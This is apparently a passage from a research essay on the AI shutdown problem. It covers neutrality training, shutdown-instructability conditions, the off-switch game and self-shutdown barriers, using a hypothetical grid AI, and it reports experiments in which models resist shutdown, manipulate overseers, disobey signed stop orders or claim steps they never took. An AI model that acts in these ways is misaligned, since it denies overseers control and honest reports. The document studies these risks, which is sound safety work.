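These results help explain Thornley's remark in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) that shutdown-seeking agents "are unlikely to be of much use". Thornley does not argue the point at length. By the first theorem, such an agent tries to get its button pressed whenever it can, and by the third, it may neglect its work to do so. Goldstein and Robinson propose barriers, as an alternative to corrigibility, to keep the agent from getting the button pressed. Thornley cites their paper as a dissenting view.

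Thorstad objects that the first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds in the street, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent that cares about human wishes may prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. It may also treat the request as evidence that continuing would be harmful, which is the idea behind the off-switch game, a model of an AI that is unsure what people want.

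Thornley agrees that developers should try to train agents to do what people want and to dislike resisting shutdown, but fears that this training may fail. Deciding what counts as resistance takes complicated human judgements. An AI might avoid shutdown by satisfying its user or by manipulating them, and only the second is resistance. Thornley therefore wants a further safeguard that relies on something simpler.

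### Preferences only between lives of the same length

The second theorem assumes that, given any two options, an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley drops this assumption. For example, someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet prefer mint with chips to plain mint.

Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths, however much better one of them is. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, a sequence of situations and actions that ends in shutdown. "Preference" here describes only behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

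*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also connects the shutdown problem with preferences that leave some options unranked. Its model requires that preferences about shutdown and preferences about everything else do not depend on each other.

If the AI running a power grid stops only when told to, people alone must decide when to stop it, because the AI would not assess whether a January evening is a bad time.

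Thornley argues that an agent with the preferences he proposes would not choose at random when asked to shut down, because a competent agent in the real world is never certain how long it will run. It chooses between gambles in which every length of run is possible and only the odds differ, and it does have preferences between such gambles.

Thornley's example is an agent that cares only about paperclips and knows that people want to shut it down:

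| | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares its options separately for each possible length of its life. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip than resisting would, whether shutdown comes early or late, so it always allows shutdown. It never accepts a loss to make one length of life more likely than another, a property Thornley calls neutrality. The proof covers every situation in which resisting would leave the agent worse off. Thornley thinks this is nearly all of them, since resistance takes time and energy that the agent could use for its goals.

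### Training an agent to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward that teaches this behaviour. The agent plays the same small game many times, collecting coins, and can choose a short or a long run each time. For a coin of value c, it receives:

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here i is the number of the current run, n is how often the agent has already chosen a run of this length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most coins it could collect in a run of this length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.8, two lengths are available, and the agent's first four runs were all long. On the fifth run, the reward is 0.8² = 0.64 times the basic reward c/m if the agent chooses a long run, and 0.8⁻² ≈ 1.56 times if it chooses a short one. The agent can't see or remember its earlier choices, so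 it can't alternate. It does best by choosing the length at random and then collecting as many coins as it can.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested this reward on neural networks. Their agents moved around small grids with walls, coins and a button that delayed shutdown. The team trained them for 100 million steps with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, then tested them on grids they had not seen. "Usefulness" is the share of the available coins that an agent collected, given the length of its run. "Neutrality" is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses between two lengths with equal probability.

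| Agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, new reward | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, new reward | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The higher usefulness surprised the team, who suspect that random choice kept the agents from learning the training grids too closely. On those grids, the agents with the ordinary reward did better.

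The team also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on multiple-choice versions of the game. In 1,000 test questions, the model trained with the ordinary reward always chose the long run with the more valuable coin. The model trained with the new reward always chose the more valuable coin for the run's length, taking the long run 436 times and the short run 564 times.

In a further test of 100 questions, the models could influence a human overseer in order to run for longer. The ordinary model did so 91% of the time and the newly trained one 47%, which is a large drop. But a neutral agent should never have done it, because the other option gave a better result for each length of run. A model that had only learned to choose at random would also be expected to do it about that often.

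A revised version of the work, *Towards shutdownable agents*, addresses this doubt with two larger models and 500 questions in which a model had to accept a loss to delay shutdown. The average probability of accepting a loss to influence the shutdown fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama-3.1-8B. Both results are well below one half, so the training had taught the models more than random choice, but they are also well above zero. The models are still small, and the questions concerned imaginary scores.

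### Would a neutral agent keep the lights on?

An AI that stops only when told to has no ongoing desire to shut down. Thornley notes that the proof also works in reverse, so a neutral agent never seeks shutdown if doing so would mean giving up something it values. If the grid AI had been neutral, it would not have spent three years looking for a flaw in its security controls.

Whether a neutral AI would spend resources to stay available depends on what threatens to stop it. Thornley defines shutdown as the receipt of a particular signal, so a breakdown is not a shutdown. In one example, a robot that collects rubbish can cross a busy road at once, with a 50% chance of being wrecked, or wait and lose a turn. The shutdown signal would come at the same time either way, and waiting has an expected utility of 3 while crossing has 2, so the robot waits. By the same reasoning, a neutral AI running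 a grid would pay for a spare server or better cooling.

An agent that is neutral about when it is shut down would give up nothing merely to make a shutdown order less likely. Thornley illustrates this with an agent that wants to increase its user's bank balance and can either work or steal. Working earns $1 and carries a 1% risk of early shutdown. Stealing earns $2 and carries a 99% risk. If the agent survives, it earns another $100 in either case. Working therefore yields $100 on average and stealing yields $3. The neutral agent still steals, because stealing earns $1 more whether or not it is shut down early.

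Thornley calls this recklessness and accepts that it is a drawback. A neutral grid AI might likewise skip a safety report to save a little money, even if doing so made the regulator almost certain to order it shut down that night. It would also have no reason of its own to guard the shutdown channel against a hacker who could send a false signal. Both examples are inferences from Thornley's definitions, since the paper does not discuss infrastructure.

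Thornley's main reply is that the agent lets people shut it down, after which they can retrain it to care about whatever it neglected. For example, retraining the thief to dislike illegal actions makes working the better choice however long the thief lives. This is a good answer where a shutdown does little harm. A utility would have to find the neglected duties before it relies on the AI, because shutting the AI down to correct one found later could cause a blackout.

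Neutral agents have an advantage over the agents of Soares and colleagues in handovers, because they take account of what happens if shutdown comes early instead of planning as if it never will. Developers can also train them to give early shutdown more or less weight. If developers taught a neutral grid AI to care about what happens to the grid after its shutdown, it would therefore have a reason to keep the control room's instructions up to date, though this too is an inference.

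A neutral agent might still stop of its own accord in one way. Thornley concedes that it may manage the news if it can, with little effort, bind itself in advance to act in a certain way when it learns something. Thornley expects most such attempts to take too much effort or to be obvious enough for people to intervene. In the remaining cases, the agent would probably commit itself to shutting down immediately "conditional on all but the very best news". Thornley considers this fairly benign because the agent isn't resisting anyone. But in a hospital or a power grid it would be a serious failure, so operators would need to make sure the AI could not set up such a commitment.

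The revised experiments revealed a smaller problem that could affect uptime. In some control questions, delaying shutdown scored better at every run length, so a neutral model should have chosen it. The trained Qwen model favoured the delay, but the Llama model had become reluctant to choose it. A grid AI with the same fault might skip a repair that would help customers because the repair would also make the AI's shutdown less likely.

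### How much performance is neutrality worth?

Thorstad argues that neutrality imposes a high safety tax, and compares the neutral agent's reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes. The argument is that you will either go to jail or not, and in both cases you will be richer if you haven't paid. It fails because paying makes jail less likely. A neutral agent likewise does as well as it can for each length of time it might run, but ignores the fact that it could often do more good by running longer.

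Thorstad applies this to the coin games. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run, or 100 if it presses the delay button. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets 100. A neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 50.5, but it gets a perfect usefulness score because the score compares each run only with others of the same length. Raising the 100 can make the loss arbitrarily large. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

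Thornley does not appear to have replied directly, but the 2025 paper addresses a similar analogy, in which a shady character offers to protect your car for $10. Whether or not someone smashes the windscreen, you would rather have kept the money, but paying is sensible because it makes the damage less likely. Thornley points out that you would rather pay and have an intact windscreen than keep the money and have a smashed one. The neutral agent has no such preference between a long life and a short one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. But Thorstad's complaint is about what the users lose, and the users of a power grid do prefer a long run of service to a short one.

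The coin game exaggerates one part of the problem. If Thornley is right that agents in the real world always choose between gambles, a deployed agent would not decide at random whether to keep running. The loss would come from recklessness like the thief's, and an operator could reduce that loss by rewarding the AI for specific duties or by taking charge of availability instead of leaving it to the AI.

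For Thorstad, whether the tax is justified depends on how likely AI systems are to resist shutdown, and the evidence for widespread resistance is thin. The size of the tax is also unknown. Cullen and colleagues have not yet measured how well neutral agents perform when their score depends partly on how long they run, which is the measure that matters most to anyone who relies on such an agent.

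## The case for making shutdown depend on its consequences

An obedient AI could still black out a region if its operator ordered it to shut down on an evening when the grid depended on it. Customers would lose their heating whether the AI wanted to shut down or was told to. On the third view, therefore, neither seeking shutdown nor obeying an order to shut down is safe unless the shutdown itself is harmless.

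### Obedience, vigilance and caution

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives the fullest mathematical account of this view. In its model, an AI first acts in a way that may influence a human. The human then either orders a shutdown, written H = 0, or lets the AI continue, and the AI decides how to respond. S = 0 means that the AI and any helpers it has created have shut down. U measures how well things turn out for the human, with zero as neutral. The paper's running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It could steer the conversation so that the user never asks to stop, or open a new chat window after the user asks to stop.

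Carey and Everitt call an AI "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If someone gives the order, for whatever reason, the AI is certain to shut down.
- **Vigilance:** if E[U] < E[U with S = 0], given what the human knows, then H = 0. The human orders a shutdown whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, and the AI's behaviour must ensure that this happens.
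- **Caution:** E[U with S = 0] ≥ 0. On average, shutting the AI down leaves the human no worse off than the neutral level.

They prove that an AI meeting all three conditions has an expected value of at least zero for the human. If stopping looks better than continuing, a vigilant human orders a stop and an obedient AI complies. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The human therefore does at least as well on average as if the AI had always shut down, and the caution condition means that always shutting down has an expected value of at least zero.

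Carey and Everitt also point out that an AI that always shuts down is beneficial if it is cautious. Once a shutdown-seeking AI can reach its switch, it shuts down regardless of orders, so obedience and vigilance no longer protect anyone. Goldstein and Robinson's claim that shutdown is a safe goal in effect assumes that the AI is cautious.

### How dependence breaks caution

Carey and Everitt added a caution requirement because an AI can obey every order and keep its overseer well informed, yet still avoid shutdown "by making itself indispensable to the human". If shutting it down would do enough damage, even a vigilant human has no reason to give the order.

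Suppose the operator of the grid AI suspects a fault that makes continuing worth −10. In the first year the old dispatch software is still there to take over, but by the third year it has gone. The numbers are invented:

| | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Value of continuing | −10 | −10 |
| Value of shutting down | 0 | −30 |
| What a vigilant operator does | Orders a stop | Lets the AI run |
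| Result | 0 | −10 |

In the third year, the AI is as obedient and the operator as vigilant as in the first. Only caution has failed, but the proof doesn't hold without it, and customers have to keep using a faulty AI.

This could happen without the AI planning it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes companies handing more and more work to AI because they would lose money otherwise, until switching it off would do too much damage. It compares this to today's power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense harm.

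A related theorem shows how easy this is to overlook. Carey and Everitt call an AI non-obstructive if the human does at least as well with it as if it had shut down, even after a change in the human's values. They prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to non-obstruction, provided the change does not make the human less vigilant. Caution is not required, because the comparison is with shutdown. In the third year the grid AI passes this test, since the outcome with it running is −10 and the outcome with shutdown is −30.

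Caution is also a weaker requirement than it looks, because it applies only to the average outcome of stopping. Suppose stopping the grid AI is worth +1 on 99 nights out of 100 and −50 on one freezing night. The average is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.49, so the AI counts as cautious. Carey and Everitt assume that U already reflects any aversion to risk, which would make the freezing night count for more. An electric utility would do better to require that stopping be acceptable on each kind of night, particularly if the AI chooses which night it stops.

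### Can anyone build an AI that meets the conditions?

Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises performance subject to all three conditions. They admit that applying it directly would require knowing the human's true utility function, in which case the designers could build an AI that maximised that function instead. They suggest approximations, such as training an AI to prefer actions with small or reversible effects. The algorithm also works only if some course of action meets the conditions. If the grid would fail without the AI no matter what the AI did beforehand, no course of action meets them, and the electric utility has to restore caution itself by maintaining a fallback.

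Carey and Everitt also describe a variant of utility indifference that addresses a problem from the previous section, where an indifferent AI had no reason to write handover instructions. Under causal indifference, an idea they credit to Jessica Taylor, the AI maximizes the sum of two scores, the one it would get if nobody orders a stop and the one it would get if somebody does. It ignores its own influence on which of these happens. In the handover example, writing the instructions lowers the first score from 100 to 99 but raises the second from 10 to 40. The total rises from 110 to 139, so this AI writes them. But their proof that causal indifference produces a shutdown instructable AI relies on assuming, among other things, that the AI's best course of action is already cautious.

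Designers can also change what counts as shutting down. Carey and Everitt warn that a direct switch-off may be dangerous for "a system in charge of an electricity network". Ideally, they write, the AI would stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to its user, which in engineering means stopping in stages. Gunter and colleagues observe that their model can satisfy the caution condition if designers count only harmless shutdowns as safe states. This definition is sensible, but it still requires someone to determine which shutdowns are harmless.

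### Shutdown in stated circumstances

Under Thorstad's rewritten conditions, what counts as good behaviour depends on the situation. In circumstances C, which Thorstad limits to existential catastrophes, the agent should shut down on request and should not try to prevent such requests. Otherwise, it should pursue its goals competently. For a grid, one could define C as the cases in which continuing to run would do more harm than shutting down, though this extension is an inference.

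Carey and Everitt's AI obeys every order, and caution limits the damage. An AI built to the extended definition would be allowed to refuse an order to stop on a freezing evening, which is the definition's appeal. But the AI would have to judge whether C applied, and if it misjudged, it could refuse an order it should have obeyed.

The definition also does little to restrain a shutdown-seeking AI. Without a ban on causing shutdown requests, an agent outside C need only pursue its goals competently, and an agent whose goal is to be shut down does that by shutting itself down. A version for infrastructure would also need to forbid the agent from shutting down unasked when that would do more harm than continuing to run.

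### The off-switch game

An AI that cares about consequences might not need such rules if it takes an order to stop as evidence about what people want. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model a robot that wants whatever is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
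- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

"The Off-Switch Game" proves that if the human always makes the right choice, waiting for the human's decision is never worse for the robot than acting immediately or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better if the robot believes its action could either help or harm the human. A rational human switches the robot off only when the action would be harmful, so a robot that aims to benefit the human has reason to allow the shutdown.

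*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates the result with Rob, an AI assistant that may book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth any value between −10 and 90 to her. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 90% chance that Alice will approve, and the booking will then be worth 45 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, slightly more than booking at once.

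This advantage disappears if Alice's answer is even slightly unreliable. Rob might mishear her, or she might lie or deceive herself. If the answer he gets is wrong with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob does better to book without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. The surer Rob is that the action is right, the less error it takes to make asking the worse choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly argue that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

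Neth also argues that an AI may not value learning what people want. An agent may prefer to avoid information that could mislead it if it gives extra weight to the worst case or isn't certain it will update its beliefs correctly.

Neth accepts that an AI is right not to defer to people who are probably mistaken, if the AI starts with reasonable beliefs about what people want. But the game was meant to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly, and specifying the AI's initial beliefs about those preferences is presumably just as hard. Neth concludes more generally that proofs that an AI will always defer need strong assumptions that real AIs may not meet, while weaker assumptions prove little.

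### Adding a stopping cost

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the value of being off to zero "without loss of generality". This is mathematically correct, because their off-switch game depends only on the difference in value between running and stopping. But that difference grows as people come to depend on the AI.

Neither they nor Neth works through a case in which stopping the AI causes a loss. In this invented example, that loss is c, so being off is worth −c. Letting the AI run is equally likely to be worth +10, −4 or −20. The human knows which value applies and stops the AI only if being off is worth more. An AI that nobody could stop would be worth (10 − 4 − 20)/3 = −4.67 on average. The value of the off switch is how much better people do on average with it than without it.

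| Stopping cost c | Cases in which the human stops the AI | Average outcome with the switch | Worth of the switch | Average outcome if the AI always stops itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 and −20 | 3.33 | 8.00 | 0 |
| 6 | −20 only | 0 | 4.67 | −6 |
| 25 | None | −4.67 | 0 | −25 |

When c is 6, for example, the three outcomes are +10, −4 and −6, which average zero. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a different measure, which compares waiting with the better of acting and switching off. It gives 3.33 when c is 0.)

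The last column shows what happens if a shutdown-seeking AI reaches its switch and stops itself in all three cases. When stopping causes no loss, this shutdown is a good failsafe, because 0 is better than −4.67. When stopping causes a loss of 6, people would have done better with an AI that nobody could stop. In every row, people do better when a human controls the switch than when the AI stops itself.

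An AI that weighs consequences also has less reason to leave the switch alone as the harm from stopping, c, increases, so it would have the most reason to resist human control in the systems people depend on most. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability ε, as Alice did. When c is 6, the AI does better by waiting for the human than by bypassing the switch if ε is below about 44%. When c is 19, the limit is about 2%. When c is 25, running is better than stopping in all three cases, so any chance of a mistaken press gives the AI a reason to disable the switch.

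A fallback has the opposite effect. If the utility keeps enough trained staff and old software to reduce c from 25 to 6, the average outcome improves from −4.67 to 0. The AI is no better, but stopping it at its worst now does less harm than letting it run.

### Who should weigh the cost of stopping?

The main objection to this view is that it gives an AI a way to argue against its own shutdown. Suppose stopping the AI would cause 6 units of harm, but the AI reports 25 and the operator believes it. The operator then lets it run even in the worst case, where stopping it would have spared people 14 units of harm. The AI could also make its claim true, for instance by taking over tasks until nobody else knew how to do them.

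Recent experiments suggest this is a practical worry. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in 142 scenarios with simulated users and tools, where the models faced decisions about themselves, such as whether to hand their work to a replacement. The models acted to prevent, delay or reverse their own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining in 26.4% of runs. The rate ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for its Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of these cases, the user did not get the outcome they needed. In 43% of them, the model appeared to comply in the conversation, but the tool log showed that it never took the step it had promised or claimed.

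The scenarios varied eight pressures, including how likely the work was to fail without the agent, which is close to the harm that stopping it would cause. Changing what the agent stood to lose had the largest effect. When it faced restriction instead of deletion, self-preservation blocked the needed outcome in 12% of runs, down from 24%. But lowering any of four other pressures led agents to appeal to the task in fewer cases. An operator may therefore find it hard to tell an honest warning about customers from an excuse.

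The usual reply is that humans, not the AI, should weigh the consequences of stopping. The AI may report what it expects to happen, but it must obey a shutdown order. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* defends a strict version, in which the order takes "lexical priority" over the AI's task, so no amount of useful work can justify disobeying it. A pilot can take over when someone switches off an aircraft's autopilot, and the paper proposes ensuring that the surrounding infrastructure can likewise bring any such system to a safe state. The AI then gains nothing by deciding that stopping would do too much harm, because someone else makes that decision.

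Carey and Everitt's conditions are compatible with this reply. Obedience requires the AI to shut down when told to, whatever the consequences, and vigilance requires the human to weigh those consequences. Carey and Everitt also consider an AI that weighs the consequences itself and shuts down whenever that seems best for the human, with or without an order. In one version of their example, the chatbot manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks, yet shuts down exactly when it should. If the user's values change and they just want the chatbot to obey, it fails them completely.

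SurvAIval slightly complicates the reply because Zhang and colleagues count handing a delegated decision back to the human as a form of delay. Some of the behaviour they record as self-preservation may therefore be what an operator would want from a grid AI.

Leaving the decision to humans also requires them to make it well. Conitzer notes that people may have trouble judging whether an AI should be shut down, and even when they judge correctly, may be tempted to keep using it for its benefits. The person who orders the shutdown may also not be the one harmed by it. A utility's manager might shut down the AI to protect the company from a lawsuit, harming a patient who relies on a home dialysis machine. Carey and Everitt's U is the overseer's, though they suggest that control through some democratic process may be better than control by individual users. Laws that require officials to consider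 disruption before ordering a shutdown are another way to account for the people who depend on the system.

The human may also know less than the AI. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the game to an AI with private information, and finds that even an AI helping a perfectly rational human sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown. Limited communication between the two can make the AI defer less often. An AI that has balanced a grid for three years probably knows more than its operator about what would fail without it. If the operator has to ask the AI what harm a shutdown would do, the decision still depends largely on the AI's judgment.

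The operator therefore needs an estimate that does not come from the AI. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent fallbacks, retained human expertise and tested transition procedures to make interruption less disruptive, and ask whether delegation "remains reversible in practice". Testing the transition would also measure the stopping cost, c. If the control room runs the grid by hand for an hour in May, the utility gets evidence about c that the AI cannot easily exaggerate, though the utility may underestimate c for a stop in January.

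## Would it stop only after people had come to depend on it?

A utility that runs its grid by hand for an hour in May can roughly estimate how damaging a stop would be that month. A year later the estimate will be out of date, because the AI will have taken over more of the work. A shutdown-seeking AI also stops when it gets past its barrier to shutdown, not when the utility chooses, and that could be in the first week or the fifth year.

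Conitzer describes a scenario in which people put a very powerful AI behind a barrier that keeps it from shutting itself down. Unable to shut down, the AI helps with many other things, and people come to rely on it, possibly for their survival. Then one day it gets past the barrier and shuts down. The barrier's success helps to cause the dependence, since no utility would replace its old software with an AI that switched itself off every few weeks.

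### Barriers that give way slowly

Conitzer thinks an AI could stop only after people had come to depend on it if the way out involves something that inherently takes a long time. For example, an AI that can try one code an hour on a combination lock with 10,000 codes has a 93% chance of still being inside after a month. The lock would look sound by then, but the AI is certain to be out within fourteen months. Conitzer suggests using, where possible, barriers of the "either you get it right away or you never will" variety. A puzzle that requires a clever idea is closer to this than one that requires patience, and a puzzle that the operator takes away after an hour is closer still.

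"Never" holds only while the AI and its surroundings stay the same, but operators update their software and connect it to new tools. If they have removed the puzzle, it can't detect an ability the AI gains in its third year, which is what the barrier was for. The remedy in effect turns the barrier into a test that a utility would run before anyone relied on the AI and would have to repeat on a separate copy before each update. Conitzer gives the remedy one sentence and doesn't discuss this.

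To keep the AI from spending all its time trying to escape, Conitzer wants conditions in which it soon gives up and turns to its work, "at least for a good while". But if it tries again later, it might succeed after people have come to depend on it.

Conitzer suggests that people could "perhaps" go back to an earlier, slightly less capable version that never found a way to shut itself down, if the damage from the shutdown is not too immediate. On a power grid it would be too immediate, because automatic protection reacts within seconds and loading an old model takes longer. Conitzer also warns that the AI may have managed to shut down because something in the world changed, such as a widely publicised discovery, and earlier versions may then be able to do the same. For example, if a mathematician publishes a quick way to break the cipher that keeps the AI from shutting itself down, an older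 model that could never have invented the method can still read about it. The utility would have to replace the cipher before it restarted anything.

### Why a middling barrier costs the most

An invented example shows how much the timing matters. Let the stopping cost grow by an amount c every month, so that a stop in month 1 costs c and a stop in month 60 costs 60c. Each month the AI has the same chance p of reaching its switch, and once it stops it stays off. The chance that it stops in month t is p(1 − p)^(t − 1), and the cost is then ct. Adding up all sixty months gives the expected stopping cost:

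c × [(1 − (1 − p)^60)/p − 60(1 − p)^60]

| Monthly chance of reaching the switch | Chance of a stop within five years | Expected stopping cost | Average cost when a stop happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Almost 100% | 2c | 2c |
| 2% | 70% | 17c | 25c |
| 0.1% | 6% | 1.8c | 30c |

An AI behind a weak barrier will almost certainly stop, but after only about two months, when hardly anyone relies on it. An AI behind a very strong barrier will probably still be running after five years. A barrier of intermediate strength holds long enough for people to reorganise their work around the AI, and then probably fails. The expected cost peaks at about 18c, when p is near 3%. This supports Conitzer's preference for barriers that an AI passes at once or never.

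The strong barrier's low average is a little misleading because a stop, though rare, costs 30c on average, the highest figure in the table. The calculation also keeps p constant, but a publicised discovery could change it suddenly. If p is 0.1% for four years and then jumps to 50%, the expected cost is about 49c, far more than any constant p can produce.

A utility has more control over c than over discoveries. If keeping its control room staff in practice makes dependence grow half as fast, every cost in the table halves.

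### Many copies behind the same lock

Conitzer's passage on dependence concerns a single AI, so applying it to several is an inference. Ten neighbouring utilities might run copies of the same model behind the same kind of barrier, each copy with a 2% chance of reaching its shutdown switch in any month. If the copies get past their barriers independently, at least one utility loses its AI in about 18% of months, but all ten almost never lose theirs in the same month. If the copies all rely on the same flaw, all ten stop together in 2% of months and none stop in the rest.

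Both cases average one stop every five months, but simultaneous stops do more damage. A utility in trouble can normally import power from its neighbours and borrow their engineers, but it can do neither if they have the same emergency. The copies could stop together without communicating, since each could read the same news. They might also help one another shut down, a possibility Conitzer raises for similar AIs.

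Using a different model or a different barrier at each utility would reduce the risk. It would also give utilities some warning, because if the AI at one stopped, the others could check their own barriers. The warning would help only if the utilities acted on it before their AIs did.

### What the operator wants, and what the AI wants

A utility whose AI shuts down in the third month of use can take a few weeks to find out why, but by the fiftieth month it will want the AI back that evening. Conitzer would accept a restart if people had first studied the shutdown and learned something that made them comfortable proceeding. Restarting the AI immediately behind a stronger barrier, however, "would make the initial failsafe pointless".

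Suppose an AI becomes dangerous when its hacking ability reaches 8 on some scale, and the barrier that keeps it from shutting itself down holds only until 5. The AI reaches 5, gets past the barrier and shuts down. The utility raises the barrier to 6 and restarts the AI, and after later shutdowns raises it to 7 and then 8. Each repair looks reasonable because the last shutdown did no harm beyond the outage. By the end, the AI can shut itself down only when it is already dangerous. Conitzer fears a race in which companies repeatedly strengthen the barrier to keep their AIs working. Even if they study each escape carefully, a dangerous ability that nobody anticipated will probably emerge eventually.

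Based on the calculation above, an operator might not wait for the first stop. Strengthening a barrier from 50% to 2% makes the expected stopping cost about eight times higher, so a utility that has done this has good reason to continue to 0.1%. That would protect its customers in the short run, but it would also disable the tripwire, which mostly protects people who are not its customers. Sienicki and Sienicki add that as people hand over important functions, they may lose the knowledge and resources needed to take them back, which makes the pressure to keep an AI running harder to reverse.

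Promising to switch the AI off in return for good work creates a similar problem, because the utility must keep the promise after a long period of good service, when people depend on the AI most. If the utility plans to keep its promise, it knows the date and can prepare. But it will be tempted to postpone the shutdown if it sees how much disruption would follow, and an AI that expects this has little reason to do the work.

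The AI may then turn to the other route, misbehaving until someone switches it off. Dependence makes this worse in a way that the literature on the manipulation objection does not discuss. If a shutdown in the first year would do the utility 2 units of damage, an AI that does 3 units is no longer worth keeping. If a shutdown in the fifth year would do 30 units, the AI has to do more damage than that, or credibly threaten to, before a sensible operator gives in. A policy of switching the AI off at its first threat also becomes harder to keep, because each shutdown would do 30 units of damage.

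An AI that needs its operator's consent to shut down has a reason to limit the disruption its shutdown would cause. It could write good handover instructions and encourage the staff to practise the handover, since the operator will let it go sooner if it is easy to replace. An AI with an ordinary goal has the opposite incentive, to make itself indispensable. This difference favours the shutdown goal, though this too is an inference. The advantage disappears if the AI expects to bypass the controls that stop it from shutting itself down, because it then needs nobody's consent.

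### Do trained systems have the goal their makers intended?

So far we have assumed that the AI has exactly the goal its makers intended. Conitzer warns that imperfect training may produce a system that appears to pursue the right objective but does something else in situations where people haven't evaluated it. For example, an AI that learned to press a shutdown button in a training game may have learned only that pressing it earns reward in that game.

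The available experiments tested the narrower question of whether language models with an ordinary task stop when told to. In the maths test by Schlatter and colleagues described earlier, a model counted as resisting if it managed to answer further questions after being warned that it was about to be shut down. Thorstad reports that Grok 4's resistance fell only from 72% to 67% when the researchers added that the instruction to comply applied even if the shutdown interrupted the task. It fell to 2% when they said that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

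Thorstad gives four reasons for caution about these results:

1. The models were not doing anything that could cause a catastrophe, or even significant harm.
2. This was a single study of a single task.
3. The problem lay largely with one model out of thirteen, and researchers already considered Grok 4 unusually risky.
4. Clearer instructions removed the resistance in a follow-up experiment.

Thorstad argues against the claim that AI might resist shutdown while causing an existential catastrophe, and the criticisms of that claim are persuasive. A utility has a more modest worry. For its purposes, we can add to the first criticism that stopping harmed nobody either.

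*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the follow-up by Rajamanoharan and Nanda at Google DeepMind, mainly tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used a stricter measure, counting a run as a failure unless the model immediately ran the command that triggered the shutdown. With no advance notice, Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. When the first message warned it that a shutdown might come and told it to comply, it did so 84% of the time. When the message also made clear that shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini complied every time. It still did when told that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model.

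The researchers read Gemini's written reasoning to find out why it had failed to comply after the simple warning. In every such case, it had written that it needed to finish its main task, or at least not lose its progress. Its reasoning also often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The researchers concluded that ambiguous instructions had caused the failures and that the test offered little evidence of a wish to survive. They did not claim that their wording would work everywhere.

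A commenter on the post thought instead that the models do reason that staying on helps with their goals, but currently give more weight to explicit instructions, and that developers can't write an instruction for every such case. One of the researchers replied that a model may have reasoned only that this shutdown would interrupt this task, which is narrower than a general habit of preserving itself.

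Either explanation is a problem for a shutdown-seeking AI. Conitzer worried that a system with a trained habit of completing its objectives would delay its shutdown to finish its secondary objective. Gemini had no shutdown goal, but its habit of finishing tasks was strong enough to compete with a direct order. A model told that its top goal is shutdown and its second goal is to balance the grid might just balance the grid, and its operator would conclude that the barrier to shutdown was working.

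A change in wording raised Gemini's compliance from 7% to 100% without giving it any new ability. This suggests that if a utility's grid AI had run for three years without acting on its shutdown goal, a software update that stated its priorities more clearly might make it do so. No experiment has shown this, but a utility that relied on such a model would have to treat a change in wording as a possible cause of a shutdown.

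### Stop orders in 63,000 trials

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) took records of software work, cut each one off at some point, inserted an order to stop and asked a model to respond. They tested seven models on 150 tasks or recorded sessions, with six wordings of the order and ten sampled positions for each, for a total of 63,000 trials. The models could check a digital signature to find out whether the order was genuine.

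The models disobeyed in 0.8% of trials on one set of coding tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in sessions recorded from real developers. The highest rate for any model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%. Some models disobeyed even after confirming an order's signature. In one case, Kimi K3 found an order genuine but asked for a postponement because its work was "complete and unsubmitted".

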